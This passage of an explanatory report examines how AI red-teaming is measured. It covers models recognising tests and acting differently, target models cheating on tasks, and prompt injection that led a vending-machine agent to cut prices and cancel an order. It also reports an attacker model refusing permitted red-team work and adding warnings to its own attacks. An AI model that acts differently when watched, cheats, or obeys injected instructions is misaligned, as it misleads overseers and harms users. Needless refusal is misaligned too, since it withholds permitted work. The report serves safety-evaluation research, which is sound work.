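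Some models bring up testing without being asked. According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In the same paper, a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six.

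Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, report that reasoning models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there appear to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the effect also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the request was a test of its safety. The failure rate in a test could therefore overstate or understate the danger in real use.

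Petri's developers have tried to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Anthropic distinguishes between accidental clues, such as a user who behaves implausibly, and clues that the test needs, such as giving the model unusual authority so that it has a chance to abuse it. The realism check and rewritten seeds in Petri 2.0 targeted the accidental clues. These changes made Claude models mention tests less often, but Anthropic had no firm evidence of whether they affected how often models recognised a test without saying so. For most target models, the rate of bad behaviour stayed about the same.

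The Dish add-on in Anthropic's Petri 3.0 runs the target model in real software. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code. A judge model then compared audits with real transcripts and had to pick the real one. It mistook the audit for the real transcript 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% without the real material. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The target models cheated on their tasks about as often with the real material as without it.

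So far, these more realistic tests have not exposed much misbehaviour that the cruder ones missed. That is mildly reassuring, but a judge still picks the right transcript two times out of three, so a target model could still notice plenty of signs that it is being tested.

The pharmacist could try a similar check by mixing 100 real conversations with 100 simulated ones and asking the model behind the chatbot to tell them apart. The same chatbot should have written the replies in both sets, because a model that seems to detect tests may only be detecting another model's style. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

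### The system that people use

A tested copy can differ from the live chatbot in its model version, standing instructions, filters or settings. For example, the live chatbot may have a filter that blocks any reply containing a dose, in which case the copy fails where the live chatbot would not. The live chatbot also has access to patients' records, so it could reveal information that the copy did not have.

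Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings, and collected 49 replies to each prompt under each combination. One setting was temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random as it rises. When they raised it, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest values, but the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose much more. A change in temperature might therefore make a large difference to people who keep trying, even if it makes none to those who ask once.

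The most direct check is for the pharmacist to repeat the failed conversation several times on the live chatbot, using the same patient messages. Even 20 repeats without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% for that conversation.

### What an answer lets somebody do

ARES's rater scores the "actionability" of a conversation from its text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a real laboratory to study the separate question of whether a person could act on such text. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models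 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is not significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

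Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (P = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most plausibly gave a modest benefit, although the range includes no benefit.

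The models' strong results on biology benchmarks did not carry over to the laboratory, perhaps because the models made errors that a novice may not spot. In their conversations with participants, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching it.

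A high actionability score therefore means that an answer looks usable, but the answer may still be wrong. ARES scores accuracy separately, so its users should read the two scores together. Even an accurate answer may not help someone who lacks the skill to carry it out, or who could have found the same information with a search engine. The trial was designed to compare what people could do with and without the model, and the scores include no such comparison.

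However, the trial does not show that high scores are harmless. It tested novices, whereas someone with laboratory training could notice a wrong sequence and ask again. No one scored the participants' conversations on ARES's criteria, so there is no way to tell how much practical help a given score represents.

The result is also a weak guide to later models. Most of the work used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate. They point out that errors in analysing sequences were one of the main obstacles for their participants, and that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of them. Only a new trial could show how much current models help.

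The pharmacist's problem is simpler in this respect because a patient needs no training to follow advice like "take two tonight", and the harm depends mostly on the medicine. She can rank her confirmed failures by what the suggested dose would do to a typical patient. She can't infer that effect from the fact that the chatbot answered.

### When two success rates are comparable

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one or a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better if the first measures survival after two years and the second after three.

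An attack success rate estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds. To define that chance, testers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and the conditions, including what the attacker knows and can do. They also have to say how they combine several attempts at one goal. Two rates are comparable if the chances they estimate are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own chance.

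One published comparison failed the first requirement. It reported success rates against a Llama 2 model of 89% of prompts for a new attack and 31% for an older one. But the new attack produced 392 replies to each prompt and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the older attack got a single reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

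Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how well repetition works without any special method. They sent 160 unaltered prompts to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% worked at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts. The two figures come from different raters, so the gap between them means little, but repeated attempts could account for most of the attack's apparent success.

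The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the pharmacist tests two chatbots with the same 100 requests for dosing advice. Chatbot A has a few serious weaknesses: it fails 80% of the time on ten of the requests and never on the other 90. Chatbot B has no particular weak spot but fails 3% of the time on every request. For a request with failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which gives these expected rates:

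| | Single attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8% | 10% |
| Chatbot B | 3% | 26% |

A looks nearly three times as dangerous as B when each request is tried once, but B looks more than twice as dangerous as A when each is tried ten times. The extra attempts barely change A's rate because they mostly repeat failures on the same ten requests, whereas B can fail on any of the 100 each time it is tried.

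Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different situations. If patients ask once and their questions resemble the test, B will give bad advice less often. If the chain is worried about people who keep asking until they get the answer they want, A is safer. Comparing a figure from one column with a figure from the other would be misleading, because a supplier who tested B with single attempts and a competitor's copy of B with ten would report 3% and 26% for the same chatbot.

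A comparison between targets can be invalid even with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts, because a rater can make more mistakes with one target than another. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based rater gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rater based on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so the choice of rater decided which model looked safer.

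### Dependence on the attacker

The same target can look safe or badly broken in a test, depending on which model plays the attacker. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) reports an experiment by Humanbound, a company that makes a red-teaming tool. Humanbound built a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4o mini that could issue refunds. Two models attacked it, each in two runs of 97 conversations with up to eight turns. An attack succeeded if the chatbot refunded an order that did not exist, which Humanbound checked in the software's logs instead of relying on a rater.

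| Attacker | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 97 (7%) | 10 of 97 (10%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 of 97 (42%) | 50 of 97 (52%) |

A company that tested only with Luna would have seen about a fifth of the failures that DeepSeek found. Luna sometimes refused to continue, and it added warnings to its own attacks, telling the chatbot not to issue a refund without confirmation. Refusals can't explain the whole gap, though. In the first run, 49 of Luna's conversations contained no refusal of the kind Humanbound counted. Even if all seven successes came from those conversations, its success rate in them would be only 14%. Blanco describes DeepSeek as playing a persistent, believable customer, while Luna behaved more like an editor or auditor.

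The experiment used one weak target that was instructed to settle requests in as few steps as possible, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek is the better attacker in general. DeepSeek also ran on two different hosting services, which may explain some of the difference between its runs. But the gap between the attackers is much too large to be chance.

Research by the company Lasso, reported in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026), found that the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model does. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attacking model and a description of its software.

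ARES's results depend on its attacker too. Clarke cautions that higher scores with ARES need to reflect greater risk rather than the way the test was set up. The published trial covered only two target models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, so it doesn't show whether ARES works on models with stronger safeguards. If the pharmacy moved its chatbot to such a model and the next run found nothing, the pharmacist could not tell whether the chatbot had improved enough or the simulated patients were too weak to test it. She could run the same agents against the old chatbot to check that they still find known failures, but she would need a stronger attacker to learn whether the new chatbot resists one.

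## What people and agents each do better

### The ARES trial

The most direct evidence on agents directed by people comes from Faculty's trial of ARES, in which seven biology experts from SecureBio red-teamed two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. According to Clarke, each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat interface, OpenWebUI, in another. The order varied between experts so that practice or tiredness would not favour one tool.

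The experts held a median of five conversations per session by hand, some up to 50 messages long. With ARES they generated hundreds across their sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a median per session and the other is a total, but a single ARES run contains 40 conversations, eight times the median for a session by hand.

Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, though not all the increases were statistically significant. Willingness, meaning how readily a model goes along with a hazardous aim, rose most consistently, with significant increases for both models. A trial with seven people can detect only large or very consistent differences. Even if the choice of tool made no difference, at least six of the seven people would get higher scores with the same tool one time in eight. Clarke doesn't say who gave the scores, or whether they knew which tool had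 produced each conversation.

More conversations give more chances of seeing a rare failure, and they also raise the highest score, even if the probes are no better. Suppose that scores on a ten-point scale follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, whoever conducts the conversations:

| Conversations | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 8.1 |

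The agents could get a higher top score even if their probes were worse. If their conversations averaged 3 instead of 4, the expected highest score among 40 would still be 6.2, more than the highest among five done by hand. The extra chances are a real benefit to an expert with one afternoon, but they are not evidence that agents write better probes. Testing that would require comparing random conversations from each session instead of the highest-scoring ones.

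Several experts said that ARES brought out more detailed and actionable answers. Working by hand remained better for creative or highly contextual exploration, especially when this required subtle biological judgement. The experts had mixed trust in the rater, although the reasons and citations it gave helped.

The trial had no session in which the agents worked without an expert, so it compares directed agents with people alone and can't show how much the experts' direction contributed.

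### People against automation

Two other comparisons favour automation more strongly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model of the same name, trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then recreated an existing contest whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

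The gap between people and GPT-Red is large, but OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part, how long they had or how many attempts each side made. The comparison also leaves out the computing power used to train GPT-Red, which was as much as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs used. This matters less if OpenAI reuses GPT-Red on many models. People and GPT-Red attacked separately, so the result doesn't show how well they would do together.

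In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, Dreadnode's website for practising attacks on AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret string. The paper reports success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

These rates are the share of cases in which a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it. Only about 2% of individual attempts worked. The "automated" group also includes people who worked partly by hand. Of its 347 cases, 160 were purely automated and had a solve rate of 76.9%, while 187 were mixed and had a solve rate of 63.1%. The 347 cases make up 5.2% of all 6,627 combinations of user and challenge, but the paper incorrectly describes that 5.2% as the share of users who used automation in some places and the share of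 attacks that involved it in others.

An easier mix of challenges doesn't explain the gap. Weighting each challenge's manual solve rate by how often people automated that challenge still gives an average of about 48%. Persistence is a more likely explanation, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. The researchers first labeled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so somebody who gave up after three messages would usually count as a manual failure. Users who wrote programs may also have been more skilled or more determined than the rest.

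Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and programs carry them out, yet cases that mixed manual and automated work succeeded less often than purely automated ones. Users may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would leave harder cases in the mixed group, so this result doesn't refute the recommendation. Still, the recommendation rests more on the researchers' interpretation than on their success rates.

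People who solved a challenge by hand were usually quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. One user obtained a secret with the 12th message by presenting the request as a riddle, while an automated session got into a protected database table on its 614th attempt. But Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so the manual times come disproportionately from easy cases.

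People did better than an automated search in a 2025 competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). At least one participant succeeded in every scenario compared, but up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the automated search had one attempt.

### People steering machine-written tests

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, an earlier study of people and models working together, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) tested AdaTest on software that processes language, such as programs that classify a sentence as positive or negative. The user of this tool starts with a few tests on a topic. A language model, GPT-3, writes many similar ones, and AdaTest runs them and shows the user those most likely to have exposed a failure. The user keeps the valid tests and sorts them into topics, and GPT-3 writes more like them in the next round.

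Ten experts used both AdaTest and CheckList, an older tool in which people write templates for tests. They had eight minutes for each task, and the researchers randomised the order of the tools. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and an expert found fewer in only one case.

Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content filter wrongly marked as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may account for part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

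*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, a version of AdaTest that gives users more control. Users can ask for tests in their own words, adapt prompts based on experts' strategies and mark a result as "not sure". Six practitioners each spent 30 minutes testing either a sentiment classifier or a question-answering system. They found 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from earlier studies of AdaTest. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the new features helped.

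In the study, the model wrote the tests that exposed 80% of the failures in the first task and 64% in the second. At first, participants mostly drew on their own experience. One wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. Later they took more ideas from the model's suggestions, and a surprising failure often led them to a new topic. The failures they found covered 26 topics.

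The participants also showed confirmation bias. Two of them, looking for errors in simple arithmetic, didn't save the questions that the system answered correctly, so they couldn't tell from their saved questions whether it had a general weakness or had just failed on a few. Another asked only for sentences showing bias against Mormons, without checking whether neutral sentences about Mormons got the same response.

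In the newer *PersonaTeaming* study, the 11 practitioners said the model's suggestions encouraged unconventional ideas even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. As in AdaTest++, people benefited partly from the ideas the suggestions prompted.

The four main comparisons differ in how fairly they treat each side:

| Comparison | Budget | Skill | Task and feedback | What it tests about direction |
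|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke on ARES | Same time, far more conversations with ARES | Same experts | Same models, but only ARES supplied automated scores | Directed agents against people alone |
| OpenAI on GPT-Red | Not reported | GPT-Red specially trained, people's skill not reported | Same scenarios, people's feedback not reported | Nothing |
| Mulla and colleagues | About 59 times as many attempts per automated session | Users chose their own method | Same challenges, which users chose freely | Very little, since mixed cases were not assigned at random |
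| Ribeiro and Lundberg, experts | Same time | Same experts | Same tasks, with live scores in both tools | Steered tests against hand-written templates |

AdaTest's trial with experts is the fairest of the four studies, but it used GPT-3, a very old model, and the experts tested simpler systems than today's chatbots. None of the four studies compares agents directed by people with the same agents working without human direction.

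### Who should do what

The trials alone aren't enough to decide how to divide the work, but practitioners' accounts help. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people, most of them doctoral students, who create or reuse red-teaming datasets.

People rather than agents should define harm, and preferably they should include some of those the system could affect. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study, people accepted tests written from their political perspective as realistic twice as often when the writer shared that perspective as when the writer was imagining it. Harm also depends on law and culture. One researcher working abroad could not decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the laws differed from those at home.

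Experts do not always know how users will react. An interviewee who worked on an AI therapy product said that psychologists had supplied sound questionnaires, but that users became impatient or anxious when a chatbot gave them in full. The pharmacist may likewise know which advice is dangerous but not how a worried patient will read it, so she should ask a few patients as well.

Choosing the scope also means deciding which harms matter most. One interviewee prioritized illegal suggestions over false news about celebrities, which excluded some harms before any testing began. Another worked from an assigned list of keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond it. Agents can suggest neglected areas, as the AdaTest++ participants found, but a person should decide which to include.

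Agents are best suited to writing variants of existing examples. In one of Ribeiro and Lundberg's tests, the classifier correctly labeled "I really liked this place" as positive but labeled the same sentence in the present tense as neutral. Few people would have the patience to look for failures like that by hand. A red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* had little convincing misinformation to test with, so they used ChatGPT to turn single items into many versions. But agents need good material to start from. Another interviewee wanted experts from different fields to supply the first examples and principles for automated tools.

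Agents can make routine follow-ups in hundreds of conversations, while a person pursues the surprising ones. One expert who tried an early version of AdaTest++ saw a sentiment classifier mark a sentence about a friend's wedding as positive, although the speaker had not been invited. The expert guessed that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. A person can form such a hypothesis from a single failure and have the agents test it on 40 cases. To counter confirmation bias, half of the cases should be ones the system would get right if the hypothesis were correct.

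The best way to judge severity is to have software sort the conversations and experts decide the serious cases. An organiser of one red-teaming competition had more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. But some judgements need a specialist. In a study of 22 practitioners, one interviewee gave the example of instructions for making poison gas, which only a professional can check for accuracy. Yet none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

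Dheekonda and colleagues write that their agent lets operators focus on strategy instead of interpreting results by hand. Help Net Security argues more convincingly that people's work shifts to deciding which of several hundred findings matter for a particular product and which are only the rater's mistakes.

Deciding what to fix requires authority over the product, which neither agents nor junior red teamers have. In *Organization Matters*, a team testing weather software found a way to get into the back end and pause the sensors linked to the AI system. Leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and the defending team could not repair the flaw. Another red teamer's boss had hinted that the defenders should win. Better agents would have found the same flaws sooner, but someone still has to be willing to delay a release because of them. At the pharmacy chain, that person should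 not be the manager whose launch date depends on the chatbot passing.

### How far to automate

The case for fuller automation is stronger than it was when people first divided the work this way, because automation can contribute new ideas, at least in prompt injection. In 2024, OpenAI described people as finding diverse issues and attacks, and automation as generating more of them at a larger scale. But an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack by itself. The attack's success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, and is now below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

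GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. People chose the three goals, and GPT-Red worked out how to achieve them.

Having many attacks is useful in itself when developers train models on them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model failed OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. A human team could not have written enough varied attacks for this training. More automation could also spare people from writing hateful or violent messages all day.

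Experts remain central where success is hard to check. A program can detect that an item's price has changed, so GPT-Red could practise with immediate, reliable feedback. Checking whether an answer would help somebody make a weapon is harder to automate. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform Dreadnode's agent at subtle reasoning over a long attack, highly context-dependent social engineering, new chains of exploits, and attacks on kinds of system that have little history of being attacked. However, nobody has formally compared the agent with skilled people.

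The amount of automation should therefore depend mainly on whether people can state the goal in advance and software can check the result. Both are possible when testing whether an agent issues a false refund. When testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous biological help, people can state the goal, but software can't fully check the result. In a search for harms that nobody has thought of, people can't state the goal in advance and software can't check the result.

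Some of the human advantages may not last. The Crucible data end in March 2025, and the participants in AdaTest++ worked with a much weaker model than those now available. Designing a process around the belief that agents can't be creative would be unwise. People's responsibility for defining harm and deciding what to fix is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on the agents being weak. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

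### The people who read the results

Clarke expects that when experts use ARES, analysis will replace exploration as the limiting factor. An expert may have ten hours for a whole domain, and reading everything from five runs of 40 could take all of that time, leaving none to follow anything up.

The material can also be distressing. According to *Organization Matters*, most companies offered red teamers no formal psychological support, and colleagues looked after one another or endured the distress. The work was also shared unequally. At one company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women. Elsewhere, students and interns did much of the red teaming.

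Agents change this burden but don't necessarily reduce it. They can write the harmful messages, which may help people who dislike doing so. Participants in *PersonaTeaming* were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote in the first person. But if a rater sorts the conversations by severity, a reviewer may read one disturbing conversation after another, while someone testing by hand gets a break whenever the model refuses or an attempt leads nowhere. Automated filters could help, but one interviewee pointed out that somebody has to label harmful material to train them.

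Most of the pharmacist's conversations would be dull, but those about deliberate overdose could be distressing. She could limit how many of these anyone reads in a day, mix them with ordinary ones and let colleagues opt out of reading them without giving a reason. The pharmacy chain should include the time these measures take, and any counselling, in the cost of the test.

Tired reviewers may also defer to the rater. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the rater flagged 67, of which 49 were false alarms. If the pharmacist accepted a third of those false alarms without properly checking them, nearly half of the roughly 34 failures she confirmed would not be real. A polished display can encourage this deference. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings, each automatically matched to a compliance standard, "is easy to mistake for security".

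The experts' mixed trust in ARES's rater may have protected them from this, but none of these studies measured how often reviewers accept a score they would otherwise have rejected. The pharmacist could find out by giving some colleagues a few conversations with deliberately wrong scores, then comparing their verdicts with those of colleagues who saw no scores.

### A trial that would settle more

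A better trial would compare people alone, agents alone, and people directing agents. Suppose the pharmacy chain gives each session four hours and $400 to cover staff time, computing and the review of results. At $100 an hour, a pharmacist working alone can use all four hours. A pharmacist who directs agents might work for three hours and spend $100 on computing while the agents run for the full four. In the agents-only sessions, the budget would cover the time somebody takes to write the goal, and the rest would go to computing. The chain would record the cost of training a specialised attacker separately, since it could spread that cost over many tests.

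Each pharmacist would work once alone and once with agents, on different rules and in random order. If the agents receive a rater's scores during the session, pharmacists should also see scores for their own conversations when they work alone. Otherwise the trial would partly test the benefit of seeing scores.

Each session would submit its ten best findings, and the organisers would also draw ten of its conversations at random. Comparing the best findings would show what each way of working achieves with all its advantages, including volume. Comparing the random conversations would show whether one way produces better probes on average, which the ARES trial could not show. The organisers should then replay each reported failure several times, so that no session gets credit for a failure that happened once by chance.

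Pharmacists who took no part would score every conversation without knowing its source. This takes more than hiding the labels, because people and models write differently. After scoring, the pharmacists should guess the source of each conversation. If they guess much better than chance, the organisers can't be sure that the scoring was blind.

The organisers could also plant 20 known weaknesses in a copy of the chatbot and count how many each session missed. One weakness might be a tendency to give dosing advice to anyone who mentions a long flight. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so this count should supplement the blinded scores.

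The trial needs a fourth group to measure the value of direction, in which the agents receive a pharmacist's topic, rules and parameters but no further help. Comparing this group with the agents-only group would show what careful preparation adds, and a comparison with the fully directed group would show whether intervening during the run is worth the pharmacist's time.

Such a trial needs more people than the seven who tried ARES. If the average benefit of working with agents is half the standard deviation of that benefit among pharmacists, about 34 pharmacists would give an 80% chance of detecting it, while seven would give only about 20%. The organisers should also include a target model with strong safeguards.

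If the agents alone found as many of the planted weaknesses as the directed agents and matched their blinded scores, the chain could have its pharmacists write rules and check findings instead of steering runs. If the directed agents found more, the fourth group's results would show whether the improvement came from the pharmacist's preparation or from her presence during the runs.
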